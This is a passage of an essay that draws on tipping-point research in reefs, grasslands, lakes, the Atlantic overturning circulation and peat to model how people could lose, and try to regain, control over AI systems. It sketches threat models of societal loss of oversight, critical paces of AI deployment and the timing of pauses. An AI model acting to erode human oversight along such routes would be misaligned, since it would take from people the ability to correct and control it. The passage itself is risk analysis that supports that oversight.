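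The Seychelles data are compatible with that forecast. After 1998 the reefs took ten years to reach 14% cover and about three more to regain the rest. If the second recovery followed the same path from 15%, it would take about nine years in all. Graham and colleagues expect severe bleaching every six or seven years, so even these unusually resilient reefs could lose coral again before fully recovering.

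### Two fertilised grasslands

Grasslands allow a cleaner test because researchers can control both the cause and its removal. Nitrogen fertiliser helps a few fast-growing plants, which shade out the rest. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, ecologists began in 1982 to fertilise plots in a field that farmers had abandoned in 1934. Each treated plot received one of eight rates of nitrogen, from 0 to about 270 kg per hectare a year, along with other nutrients. The ecologists left six of the 54 plots untreated as controls. After ten years they stopped fertilising a randomly chosen half of the treated plots.

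Isbell, Tilman and colleagues (2013) reported the results two decades later in *Low biodiversity state persists two decades after cessation of nutrient enrichment*. In plots that had received a lot of nitrogen, soil nitrate fell soon after fertilising stopped, but the number of plant species stayed far below that in the control plots. In most plots, a single grass, *Elymus repens*, was either rare or almost completely dominant. A lack of seed did not seem to explain the missing species, because plots along the edge of the experiment, next to the surrounding species-rich field, had no more species than those in the middle. Isbell and colleagues concluded that the plots had probably entered a second stable state, though they could not rule out a very slow recovery.

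Slow recovery now looks more likely. *Prolonged Nutrient Enrichment Slows the Recovery of Biodiversity and Productivity* (He, Barry and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to four decades and included plots that had received fertiliser for 32 years.

| Nitrogen per hectare a year | Years of fertilising | Number of plant species afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| up to 54 kg | 10 | back to control level within ten years |
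| up to 54 kg | 32 | no recovery in the first ten years |
| 95 kg or more | 10 | no recovery for 20 years, then a rise, but still below control level in the fourth decade |
| 95 kg or more | 32 | little sign of recovery in the first ten years |

Anyone who stopped watching Cedar Creek in 2011, after two decades without change, would have been misled, because the system later improved. A recovering system can look stuck because of the same slowing that can make a relapsing lake look like a success. In the fold equation, if r is raised to 0.40, just past the return threshold, x starts rising from −1 at a rate of 0.40, but the rate drops to 0.015 near −0.58. An observer during that slow period could easily conclude that the loss was permanent. At Cedar Creek, a gradual loss of stored nitrogen is another possible explanation for the delay, and the data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

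The Park Grass Experiment at Rothamsted in England, which began in 1856, had a very different result. Some of its plots received 96 kg of nitrogen per hectare every year for more than 130 years. In 1989 the researchers split these plots and stopped adding nitrogen to one half of each. According to *The electronic Rothamsted Archive (e-RA)*, some of those halves are now as diverse as plots that never received any nitrogen. Most of the change came within the first few years. The main exception was an unlimed plot where the fertiliser had made the soil extremely acid, and the soil stayed acid after the nitrogen stopped.

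Ten years of nitrogen suppressed diversity for decades in Minnesota, but more than a century of nitrogen at nearly the same rate did not in England. Storkey, Macdonald and colleagues (2016), in *Recovery of the Park Grass Experiment from long term Nitrogen addition*, say they had expected a lasting legacy. They attribute its absence to haymaking. Workers cut and remove the grass at Park Grass twice a year, which removes nutrients and prevents both a build-up of dead leaves and the dominance of a few species. Nobody mows or burns the field at Cedar Creek, where plots dominated by *Elymus* often had a thick layer of litter.

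Cleaner air also helped at Park Grass. Nitrogen deposited from the atmosphere fell from about 45 kg per hectare in 1996 to about 21 kg in 2010–2012, and diversity rose even on plots that still received fertiliser. But 21 kg is more than double the amount at Cedar Creek, so cleaner air can't explain why Park Grass did better. Mowing is a more convincing explanation, though the sites also differ in soil, climate and species. *Trade-off between pollinator-wildflower diversity & grassland yields* also notes that the Victorian design of Park Grass has no replicated plots. Isolating the effect of mowing would require an experiment that mowed some plots and left others unmown.

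Fast recovery may be unusual. In *Deficits of biodiversity and productivity linger a century after agricultural abandonment*, Isbell, Tilman and colleagues found that plant diversity in 21 grasslands and savannahs had only partly returned a hundred years after farming ended. They also cite a Czech mountain grassland that kept its altered mix of species for over six decades after fertilising stopped.

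### Yellowstone: returning the wolves

The return of wolves to Yellowstone National Park in 1995 and 1996 is the best-known attempt to restore an ecosystem by putting back a missing part. Hunters had eliminated the wolves by the 1920s. Elk then browsed the streamside willows heavily, and beavers, which eat willows and build dams with them, disappeared from many streams. Without dams, the streams cut deeper into their beds and the water table fell, so the willows had less water as well as more elk eating them.

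In *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?*, Hobbs, Johnston and colleagues (2024) report a 20-year experiment on what willows needed to grow along small streams in the park's northern range. They built dams to raise the water table on some plots, fenced elk out of some, did both on others and left the rest alone. Willows grew tall where they had both water and protection from elk. On the untreated plots, most stayed short, even though wolves had been hunting the elk for more than two decades. The wolves had reduced one cause of the damage, but the water table was still low, and beavers could not easily raise it without tall willows to build with.

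Other researchers think the wolves had a larger effect. Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, estimated that average willow crown volume grew by about 1,500% between 2001 and 2020. Daniel MacNulty and other critics replied that the team had calculated volume from height with a formula that doesn't suit heavily browsed plants. Willows have clearly recovered in some places, but on the small streams the experiment is stronger evidence because it changed water and browsing separately.

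### Hundreds of restorations, thousands of experiments

Incomplete recovery is common beyond these famous cases. *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) compared recovering ecosystems with undisturbed ones, using data from 3,035 plots. In an average year of recovery, the damaged sites had 46 to 51% fewer organisms and 27 to 33% less species diversity. *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018) drew on 400 studies and found that most ecosystems were improving but few had recovered completely, and that recovery slowed with time.

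As with the lakes, slow recovery alone is not evidence of hysteresis. If a grassland with only one stable state closes 5% of the remaining gap each year, 36% of the gap is left after 20 years and 13% after 40. Jones and colleagues also found that active restoration worked no better on average than ending the disturbance. However, people may choose active restoration mainly for the sites least likely to recover by themselves, which would make it look less effective than it is.

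If tipping points were common in nature, experiments that increase the pressure on ecosystems should reveal them. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues looked for them in 36 meta-analyses covering 4,601 field experiments and rarely found any (*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, 2020). Responses mostly grew larger and more variable as the pressure increased, without a sudden jump at any particular level. The researchers argued that ecologists should stop expecting to use thresholds to manage nature.

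Such an analysis can miss thresholds even if every one of those ecosystems has one. Suppose that each of 100 plots drops from 20 plant species to 5 when nitrogen passes a certain level, and that these levels are spread evenly between 0 and 100 kg. The average across all plots then falls steadily, by 0.15 species for each extra kilogram, even though each plot loses its 15 species abruptly. Random variation also hides thresholds. When Hillebrand and colleagues simulated data that contained thresholds, even small amounts of random variation made the thresholds undetectable.

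Many experiments are also too short. At Cedar Creek, plots with moderate nitrogen took three decades to lose as many species as heavily fertilised plots had lost in one, so a ten-year study would have missed most of the damage. *Nonlinear thinking in ecology and evolution* suggests that differences in timing may be why a threshold sometimes appears at one level of an ecosystem, such as its individual organisms, and not at another. The synthesis of a *Special feature* on long-term ecological records makes a similar argument against the sceptics, citing sediments that show ecosystems reorganising over long periods. An experiment also can't detect hysteresis if it only adds pressure and never removes it.

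The 2020 analysis therefore doesn't rule out tipping points, but it undermines their use as safety limits. A threshold that researchers can't locate in thousands of experiments is little help in deciding how much pressure is safe. A regulator proposing a "safe" level of AI capability or deployment would face the same difficulty with much less data.

### What separated recovery from failure

Recovery depended on organisms that had survived the damage. In the Seychelles these were adult corals, and on lightly fertilised plots at Cedar Creek they were probably plants that had persisted in small numbers or as buried seeds. Survivors could not restore a system if something blocked their return, as litter and a dominant grass seem to have done on the heavily fertilised plots.

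How long a system spent under pressure also affected its recovery. The best evidence is from Cedar Creek, because its plots shared the same soil and climate. At Park Grass, however, long exposure did much less harm where the hay harvest kept removing what would otherwise have accumulated. The mowing continued throughout the years of fertilising, so it preserved the grassland's ability to recover before anyone tried to restore it.

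Finally, the cause had to stop and not return. At Dairy Bull, the warm water of 2005 arrived within two years of the last survey in the recovery study. At Yellowstone and on the acid plot at Park Grass, people removed the original cause, but it had created a second one that remained.

If human control over AI behaves in a similar way, which nobody has tested, three hypotheses follow. First, people should regain control more easily where some of them can still do the work and the institutions that would supervise it, such as courts and inspectorates, still operate. Trained people elsewhere would help less if installed systems left them no role to return to, just as seed from the next field did little for plots choked with litter. Second, recovery should be easier in organisations that regularly take tasks back from AI while they are still using it, the counterpart of mowing. Third, a halt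 to deployment should work only if it lasts longer than the recovery takes. A six-month pause between two surges of deployment might be too short to help, like a few cool years between heatwaves on a reef.

The more widespread a loss is, the less outside help there is for recovery. A hospital that had lost the ability to check its AI systems could hire people with that skill from other hospitals. After a worldwide loss of control, people would have to rebuild from whatever capacity they had left, much as the Seychelles reefs had to regrow mostly from what was still alive on them.

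## Ocean currents, ice-age jumps and burning peat: three routes to tipping

Whether slowing or pausing the growth of AI could keep people in control depends partly on how they would lose it, because a slowdown that prevents one kind of tipping can be useless against another. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2018), in *Tipping points in open systems*, the corrected version of a 2012 paper, distinguish three kinds. In bifurcation-induced tipping, slow forcing makes the present stable state disappear, as in the fold. In noise-induced tipping, random shocks push the system out of a basin of attraction that still exists. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to follow, even though they cross no critical level. Each can tip a system on its own, and a real system may combine them.

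### A critical level: the Atlantic overturning circulation

In climate science, a "tipping element" is a large part of the climate system that can tip. A 2022 assessment listed nine with global effects and seven with mainly regional ones. They tip at very different speeds. The Greenland ice sheet may have a threshold near 1.5 °C of warming, but it would take about 10,000 years to melt. In the Labrador Sea, the winter mixing that carries surface water into the deep ocean has a threshold near 1.8 °C and could stop within about a decade. For the Atlantic overturning circulation as a whole, the central estimates are a threshold of 4 °C and a transition time of 50 years.

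This circulation brings warm, salty water north near the surface. In the subpolar Atlantic and the Nordic Seas, the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser and mixes downwards in winter, a process called deep convection. Dense water then flows back south at a depth of one to two kilometres. Salt from the south helps make the northern water dense enough to sink. If the flow weakens, less salt arrives and the surface water becomes fresher and lighter, which weakens the flow further in what is called the salt-advection feedback.

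Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, trace how a collapse unfolds in climate models. Warmer air first reduces the heat that the northern seas lose in winter, which weakens convection. With less mixing, fresh water stays at the surface and weakens convection further. Convection then collapses within 20 to 30 years. The deep current lasts longer because the dense water stored along the western edge of the ocean takes about 50 years to wear away. Growing sea ice counteracts the collapse by making the water saltier, but its effect is too late and too small to prevent it.

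To look for hysteresis, modellers add freshwater to the North Atlantic very slowly and watch for the circulation to collapse. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) describes a climate model in which the collapse came at about 0.5 million cubic metres of freshwater per second. That is roughly 65 times Greenland's present melt rate, though the researchers think the real circulation is closer to its threshold than the model's. In a simpler model that divides the Atlantic into five boxes, they found a range of freshwater inputs over which the circulation is bistable, with a fold at each end, so cutting the freshwater to just below the collapse threshold would not restart the current. Warming the northern air by 5 °C lowered that threshold from 0.49 to 0.34 million cubic metres per second.

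Experts disagree about whether the real circulation could collapse this century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found no abrupt collapse before 2100 in any of the latest generation of models, according to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2025). Most of those models leave out meltwater from Greenland, which might make the circulation seem more stable than it is. In that paper's simulations, adding the meltwater weakened the circulation further, especially after 2100, but did not cause an abrupt or irreversible collapse.

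Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks report that in simulations that continue to 2300, the deep part of the circulation shut down in every model under the highest emissions, and in at least one model under every emissions scenario. This is consistent with the finding for 2100, because a collapse that starts late this century would finish in the next. But they also ask whether the circulation now collapses too easily in the models. Direct measurements of the current show no significant trend since 2005, and some of the models warm too much in response to carbon dioxide. They recommend checking each step in the chain, but don't claim that the models are probably wrong.

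Two other results from 2026, each from a single model, differ on whether there is a point of no return. tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi* reports a 10 to 23% chance, estimated from 21 simulations, that collapse is already unavoidable, with an average of 84 years between the critical point and full collapse. Researchers at the Danish Meteorological Institute found no point of no return in their model. According to UA.News' *Model found no point of no return for AMOC collapse*, the flow fell by almost two-thirds at 7 °C of warming and began to recover as soon as the warming reversed, though full recovery could take several centuries.

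Sixty-one experts met in June 2026 to discuss the question. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts broadly agreed the circulation will weaken and considered two stable states plausible, but disagreed about whether realistic emissions could tip it. It also recommends that modellers test for tipping with carbon dioxide instead of added freshwater, because the two weaken the current in different ways. The freshwater experiments are therefore good evidence that the Atlantic can have hysteresis, but weaker evidence that global warming would push it over the fold.

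The counterpart for human control of AI would be a critical level of AI capability, or of dependence on AI, beyond which no arrangement with people in charge is stable. That might happen if AI systems became so much cheaper and faster than human supervisors that any firm or army that kept its supervisors lost out to those that did not. Slower growth in capability or dependence would only delay the crossing. In the fold equation, r takes 38.5 years to fall from 0 to the threshold at 0.01 a year, and 77 years at half that speed. The extra time helps only if people use it to move the threshold or to stop short of it. A pause below the critical level would prevent the crossing for as long as the pause lasted.

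Models of the Atlantic also show why people might pause too late. The deep current keeps flowing for decades after convection has stopped. Similarly, experienced staff and old procedures might keep human oversight working for some years after organisations stop training replacements. Anyone who measured only the quality of oversight would not notice the problem until long after it began.

### Chance: the jumps of the last ice age

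Greenland's ice cores record about 25 abrupt warmings during the last ice age, known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Each time, the temperature in Greenland rose by roughly 5 to 16 °C within decades, then fell back over centuries or longer. Most explanations involve the Atlantic circulation switching between a weaker and a stronger state.

Researchers disagree about what triggered each jump. Some saw a regular spacing of about 1,500 years, which would suggest an internal cycle or an outside pacemaker. Others calculated that the gaps look like those between random events. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen found no sign before the jumps of the loss of stability expected near a fold, and concluded that random fluctuations had caused them. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, though, because the jumps were more common in some parts of the ice age than in others. This suggests that slow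 changes in ice sheets or carbon dioxide affected how easily a fluctuation could trigger a jump.

A similar argument concerns the much longer cycle of the ice ages themselves. Ashwin and colleagues describe a simple climate model by Alfonso Sutera in which random weather moves the Earth between a warm and a cold state about once every 100,000 years. This matches the average interval in the record but doesn't explain why the real cycle is regular.

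The average wait for such a jump has a formula. If we add random shocks of strength σ to the fold equation, and let V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − rx be the height of its landscape, the expected time before the system leaves its valley is approximately:

T ≈ 2π / √(V″(s) · |V″(b)|) × e^(2ΔV/σ²)

Here s is the stable state, b is the boundary, V″ is the curvature of the landscape at each, and ΔV is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. When r = 0, the ridge is 0.25 high and the curvatures are 2 and −1, so the formula becomes 4.44 × e^(0.5/σ²). With σ = 0.3, the expected wait is about 1,150 time units. Reducing the shocks by a third, to σ = 0.2, makes the wait about a thousand times longer, or about 1.2 million time units.

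The expected wait depends almost as much on the forcing, r. With σ = 0.2, lowering r from 0 to −0.1 cuts the wait from 1.2 million time units to about 13,000, and lowering r to −0.2 cuts it to about 350. Over that range, the stable state falls only from 1.00 to 0.88. Most real cases of noise-induced tipping probably involve some earlier drift in the forcing.

Past survival is also poor evidence of safety. A system with an expected wait of 1,150 time units before tipping has about an 8% chance of tipping in any period of 100 units, however long it has already lasted. Surviving the first 100 units therefore hardly distinguishes it from a system with an expected wait of 1.2 million, which would almost always survive that long.

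The shock might be a war, a financial panic or a large cyberattack that leads a government to let AI make decisions it had meant to keep for itself. This could happen even if AI capability and dependence on AI were both well below any critical level and the trend looked safe. The formula does not cover shocks that someone creates in order to cause such a handover.

A pause that holds r at −0.2 leaves the expected wait at 350, so the risk of an accident of this kind continues for as long as the pause does. Moving back to −0.1 would help far more, and so would limiting the size of the shocks, for example with a rule that no single AI system may run both a power grid and its backup. If control had already tipped by accident, there would be no rise in the forcing to undo, so people would have to push the system back over the ridge, as lake managers do when they remove fish.

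### A critical pace: peat that heats itself

Peat is partly decayed plant matter, and the microbes that break it down give off heat. Warmer peat decays faster, which produces more heat. The soil can still settle at a stable temperature if the air temperature is steady, because faster decay uses up the peat until it produces no more heat than the soil can lose. This takes time, so the speed of warming matters. If the air warms slowly, the store of peat shrinks as decay speeds up, and the soil stays only slightly warmer than the air. If it warms too fast, a large store of peat is still left to decay quickly, and the soil temperature rises sharply because heat builds up faster than it can escape.

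Climate modellers call this the compost-bomb instability. The evidence for it comes mainly from models. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a mismatch between the warming of soil and air may also cause "zombie fires", which smoulder in peat and later flare up again. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin, 2023) classifies rate-induced tipping as reversible when the system makes a large excursion and then returns. The peat models belong to that class because the soil eventually cools again, but the carbon it released stays in the air. People might likewise lose control of AI for a time and then regain it, but be unable to undo what happened in between.

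The simplest equation with a critical pace comes from Ashwin and colleagues. With the letters changed, it is:

dx/dt = (x + L)² − m, where L rises at speed v

For any fixed level of forcing L, there is a stable state at x = −L − √m and a boundary at x = −L + √m. As L rises, both move down together and the distance between them stays the same, so there is no fold. To avoid tipping, the system only has to keep up with the moving stable state. It can move down no faster than m, a speed it reaches halfway between the stable state and the boundary. If L rises at a rate v below m, the system follows the stable state at a constant distance. If v is above m, the system falls further and further behind until the boundary passes it and it tips, whatever the level of L.

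With m = 1 and v = 0.5, the system settles at a distance of 1.41 from the boundary, compared with 2 when L is not moving. At v = 0.9 the distance is 0.63, so a smaller shock would tip it. A system that is already behind also has a lower critical pace. If it starts three-quarters of the way from the stable state to the boundary, the critical pace is 0.75 instead of 1. A regulator with a backlog might therefore be unable to keep up with a pace that a better-prepared agency could handle.

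Even change that looks slow can exceed the critical pace. Wieczorek and colleagues point out that tipping depends on how fast the stable state moves, and a small change in the forcing may move it a long way. If a modest gain in AI capability meant that a hospital had to redesign its whole system of checks, the hospital might not be able to keep up with modest gains every year.

The Atlantic circulation may also be subject to rate-induced tipping. Van Westen and colleagues raised carbon dioxide in their climate model to about four times its pre-industrial level at three different speeds. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still strong at 5.5 °C of warming. At 2.5 and 5 parts per million a year, it began to collapse at about 2 °C. Actual carbon dioxide levels rose by an average of 2.6 parts per million a year over the past decade. Under slow warming in the model, the deep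 ocean became lighter at the same rate as the surface, and stronger evaporation and retreating sea ice kept the northern water salty. Under fast warming, the surface water became lighter first and stopped sinking.

This is strong evidence that pace matters in that model, but the team had already added a large, steady flow of freshwater to correct for the model's excessive stability. When they added less, the circulation recovered under a mid-range emissions scenario in which it had otherwise collapsed. They also don't know whether the collapsed circulation would recover after 2500. If they are right about the pace, the usual search for a critical temperature is partly misdirected, which would help explain why estimates of it vary so widely.

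Human institutions may have critical paces too, but there is little evidence for them. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that societies can tip when problems arrive faster than people can devise and apply solutions. They offer Brexit and financial crashes as illustrations, but nobody measured a critical pace in either case. In their network model, each member helps its neighbours to adapt. Poorly connected members tip first, and well-connected ones follow once they lose the neighbours that supported them. If regulators followed this pattern, small local ones would fail before large national ones, and their failure would weaken the large ones.

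*Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (Yoshioka, 2026) applies a rate-tipping model to data on the membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives, which rose and then fell between 1963 and 2023. In the model, a group shrinks when it is below a minimum viable size, which changes over time. The model reproduces the membership record, but Yoshioka presents this as a proof of concept. A gradual decline in the appeal of fishing might explain the same curve.

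The worry with AI is that courts, regulators and employers could adapt to any given level of capability but not to the speed at which it arrives. Researchers measure how fast capability grows, for example by tracking how long it takes for the length of task that AI systems can complete to double. If that length doubled every six months and a law took two years to draft and bring into force, AI systems could complete tasks 16 times as long when the law took effect as when drafting began. Assessments can become outdated just as quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face came only five months after the Safety Report's reassurance about current systems.

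Nobody seems to have measured m, the fastest pace at which such institutions can adapt, or shown that they have a critical pace. The value of v is also uncertain, because it depends on what makes oversight harder. Suppose task length doubles at regular intervals. If each doubling adds the same amount of work for supervisors, v stays constant and some institutions might keep up indefinitely. If the work grows in proportion to task length, v doubles each time and will eventually exceed any fixed m.

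If the only danger is how fast AI grows, keeping growth below the critical pace would prevent people from losing control, whatever level AI eventually reached. This is the best argument for slowing AI down without stopping it, but it fails if there is also a critical level.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

Because a system moves slowly where its stable state has just disappeared, as some relapsing lakes may have done, it can cross a critical level and still recover if the forcing returns soon enough. Suppose that r in the fold equation dips below −0.385 and comes back along a smooth arc (a parabola). For small overshoots, solving the equation near the fold shows that the system avoids tipping if:

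e × t² < 4/√3 ≈ 2.3

Here e is the greatest excess beyond the threshold and t is the time spent beyond it. The largest excess that the system can survive is proportional to 1/t². It can survive an excess of 0.01 for about 15 time units, but an excess of 0.04 for only 7.6. The length of a time unit depends on how fast the system responds. An overshoot of several years might be harmless in an ocean that takes decades to change, whereas one of a few hours might be too long for a network of software agents.

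Beyond the threshold, a pause would no longer be enough, because it stops the excess from growing but does not remove it. With r held 0.01 beyond the fold, the system tips in about 24 time units. Someone has to reverse the forcing quickly. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, looked for the way to steer such a system back with the least control effort. They proved that in the simplest fold equation, each planned course of forcing after the initial disturbance has exactly one critical speed. The system recovers if the controller completes the course faster than that, and tips if the controller is slower. With AI, the critical speed would set a deadline for governments and companies, which would first have to agree that they had crossed the threshold.

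O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, studied a model of plants and the animals that graze on them. If plant growth speeds up gradually, the grazers thrive. If it speeds up too quickly, the plants become overgrown and hard to graze, which lets them grow further, and the grazers die out. Reversing the trend still saves the grazers at a "point of return", but is too late to save them at a "point of no return".

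The equation for a critical pace also has such points. Let m = 1 and suppose L starts to rise at a speed of 1.1 from rest. A complete stop saves the system if it comes within 8 time units. Slowing to 0.9, which would have been safe from the start, works only if it happens within 6.5 time units. If L rises at a speed of 2, these deadlines shrink to 1.6 and 1.1 time units. A modest slowdown of AI might therefore be enough if it came early, but a full pause would be needed later.

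A pause doesn't prevent tipping if L rises too fast afterwards. If L alternates between standing still for three time units and rising at 1.6 for three, its average speed is 0.8, which is below the critical pace. The system still tips during the first surge, because 2.4 time units at 1.6 are enough to carry it past the boundary. If companies kept improving their AI systems during a halt in deployment and released everything when it ended, the surge could do more harm than steady growth.

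O'Keeffe and Wieczorek also found "points of return tipping", at which reversing the change in conditions itself causes the collapse. This can happen when a system has adjusted to new conditions and its new equilibrium lies outside the basin it would need to be in to avoid collapse under the old ones. A hospital that had reorganised its staff around AI might be in that position. If a government banned the systems overnight, the hospital might turn to whatever unapproved AI its staff could find, leaving the authorities with less control than before the ban. A gradual withdrawal would give the hospital time to rehire.

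## The Peter Lake experiment: warning signs before a shift

People can act before a point of no return only if they know it is near. The state of the system may not show this, since x in the fold equation falls by only a fifth while most of the forcing takes effect. The speed at which the system recovers from small disturbances falls much more, an effect called critical slowing down. Ecologists have tested whether it can give a usable warning. Their best-known tests took place in Peter Lake, a 2.7-hectare lake in northern Michigan.

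### Slower recovery near a fold

Close to a stable state s, a small disturbance dies away at a rate set by the slope of dx/dt against x at that point. For dx/dt = r + x − x³, the slope is 1 − 3s², so the recovery rate, λ, is 3s² − 1. It reaches zero at s = 0.577, where the upper state disappears.

If small random shocks of strength σ keep hitting the system, two statistics change with λ. The variance of x, which measures how widely x scatters around its stable state, is σ²/(2λ). The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between two measurements of x taken a time τ apart, is e^(−λτ).

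| Forcing r | Recovery rate λ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance, compared with r = 0 | Correlation of measurements 0.5 time units apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.37 |
| −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.65 |
| −0.38 | 0.19 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.91 |

Both statistics rise because the effect of one shock has not faded when the next arrives. Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, describe two further signs. Slow fluctuations come to outweigh fast ones, and the distribution of measurements becomes lopsided because the system spends more time near the boundary. An observer can calculate all four from a series of measurements without knowing the equation or the forcing, so the method appeals to people who manage systems they don't fully understand.

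### Adding bass to a lake

In 2008 Peter Lake held mostly small fish, which eat *Daphnia* and other tiny grazers. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes how the team slowly destabilised this food web by adding largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The lake already had 39 adult bass, and the team added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in the summer of 2009. The bass bred, producing about 1,300 young in 2009. The small fish began to gather in shoals and then dwindled, larger grazers became more common, and the quantity of algae swung up and down. By mid-August 2010, the lake resembled neighbouring Paul Lake, a bass-dominated lake that the team had left alone as a control.

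Floating sensors measured chlorophyll in both lakes every five minutes. Slow fluctuations began to outweigh fast ones in Peter Lake in late 2008. In July 2009, its recovery rate fell almost to zero and its autocorrelation rose almost to one. Its variance was high for most of that summer. The signals faded in the second half of the following summer, as the new food web settled. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the warnings came more than a year before the shift was complete.

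However, that lead time is measured to the end of the shift. The food web was already reorganising when the strongest signals appeared, so a manager would have had less than a year to prevent the shift. The team had also created nearly ideal conditions for detecting warning signs, with change that was slow compared with the lifespan of plankton, precise sensors, and a control lake that had the same weather. The researchers do not know what mechanism drove the shift, so the lake may not have crossed a fold. Carpenter says in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method needs intense and continuous monitoring.

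### Stopping when the alarm sounds

The 2011 study left open whether anyone could use such a warning to reverse a shift. In June 2015 the researchers tried to do this in Peter Lake. They first agreed how far its signals had to depart from those in Paul Lake before they would stop fertilising, then began adding ten times the lake's natural daily input of phosphorus. They stopped on 30 June, after 28 days, according to Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019), in *Long-term studies and reproducibility*. The algae in Peter Lake soon declined, while a third lake that the team kept fertilising had a large bloom.

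Michael Pace, who led the trial, told the University of Virginia (2017) that the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom. Carpenter told WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, that the lead time was two to about six weeks, compared with a few days for earlier forecasts. Lead times varied more widely across the whole series of trials. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, report on six lake fertilisations, five of which produced blooms. Warnings came between 1 and 61 days ahead, and in one case there was none.

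Peter Lake was an easy case to reverse. Pace and colleagues found that its spring phosphorus was about the same whether or not they had fertilised it the summer before, so fertilising left no legacy like the one that kept Lake Veluwe turbid. In seven of nine fertilised summers, the algae grew roughly in proportion to the nutrients, as they would in a lake with one stable state. The 2015 trial is therefore good evidence that people can act on an alarm in time, but it provides little evidence about whether they could reverse a shift with hysteresis.

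In the other two summers, 2013 and 2014, similar amounts of nutrients produced far less algae, apparently because the water was unusually dark. Someone who knew only how much fertiliser had gone in would have predicted a bloom. Monitoring the lake itself avoids that mistake, although Pace still thinks limiting nutrients from the start is better than relying on warnings.

### Dating an Atlantic collapse

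Some scientists have tried to use the same signals to predict when a system will tip. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to the distance left to the threshold. If the forcing changes steadily, the squared rates measured in different years fall roughly on a straight line that reaches zero when the system tips.

Peter Ditlevsen, who had found no such signals before the ice-age jumps, used a more elaborate version of this idea with Susanne Ditlevsen. Because long direct measurements of the Atlantic circulation don't exist, they used sea-surface temperatures in the subpolar North Atlantic. Their paper, *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), estimated with 95% confidence that the collapse would occur between 2025 and 2095. Early warning is possible only if the record is long enough to reveal a change in the signals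 before the system reaches the threshold, and if a chance shock doesn't tip the system first. The paper describes these conditions as only "marginally fulfilled" by about 150 years of records.

The fold equation shows how sensitive such dates are to measurement error. Suppose r falls from 0 by 0.01 a year, so that the upper state vanishes after 38.5 years, and someone measures the recovery rate in years 10 and 20. With perfect measurements, the straight line predicts year 36. The prediction becomes year 26 if the second measurement is 20% too low, and year 95 if it is 20% too high.

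In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and her co-authors argued that the uncertainties are too large to predict from historical data when the Atlantic circulation will tip, even if it is approaching a threshold. They questioned whether past trends will continue and whether temperatures in one region represent the whole circulation. They also pointed out that early measurements were sparse, so better coverage and the methods used to fill gaps can change the statistics even when the circulation hasn't changed. These objections undermine the interval of 2025 to 2095, because its stated confidence doesn't account for uncertainty in the assumptions behind it.

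The evidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) is losing stability does not depend on a predicted collapse date. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023), in *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, simulated a collapse and found that the usual statistical signals depended on which period they analysed. They proposed a physical signal instead, the amount of freshwater that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded from observations that the real circulation is on course to tip. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports critical slowing down in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and climate models, in agreement with a freshwater measure. But the modelled signal matched the observed one only under warming beyond the Paris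 Agreement goal, which the paper takes as a sign that the models overestimate the circulation's stability.

### Missed shifts and false alarms

Critical slowing down gives no warning of tipping caused by noise alone. If r stays at −0.2, the recovery rate stays at 1.32 until a run of shocks pushes the system over the boundary, so the statistics don't change beforehand.

Fast forcing also weakens the warning, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge. In the equation for a critical pace, with m = 1, the recovery rate is 2 at every fixed level of forcing, so tests run while the forcing was paused at successive levels would show no change. Recovery slows only while the forcing is rising, to 1.41 at a speed of 0.5 and 0.63 at 0.9. A gradual acceleration could give some warning, but a sudden surge past the critical pace would leave no time for one.

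The signals have performed poorly in ordinary monitoring data. Gsell and colleagues tested 16 records from five lakes with well-documented shifts for four signals each. At least one signal appeared before the shift in 14 of the records, but 44% of the 64 tests failed, and only three of the trends were clearly distinguishable from chance. At Lake Veluwe, none of the four signals appeared in the record of non-algal turbidity, the main cause of the lake's slow recovery.

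Infrequent sampling may explain part of this record, because managers measured the lakes every two weeks or every month, while the sensors in Peter Lake took 288 readings a day. Another possible explanation is that many of the shifts were not folds. O’Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied algae and animal plankton in nine lakes and found that only four of the 18 groups had changed in the way a fold predicts. The best warning method they tested was right 71% of the time, but the uncertainty was wide enough that it may have done no better than chance.

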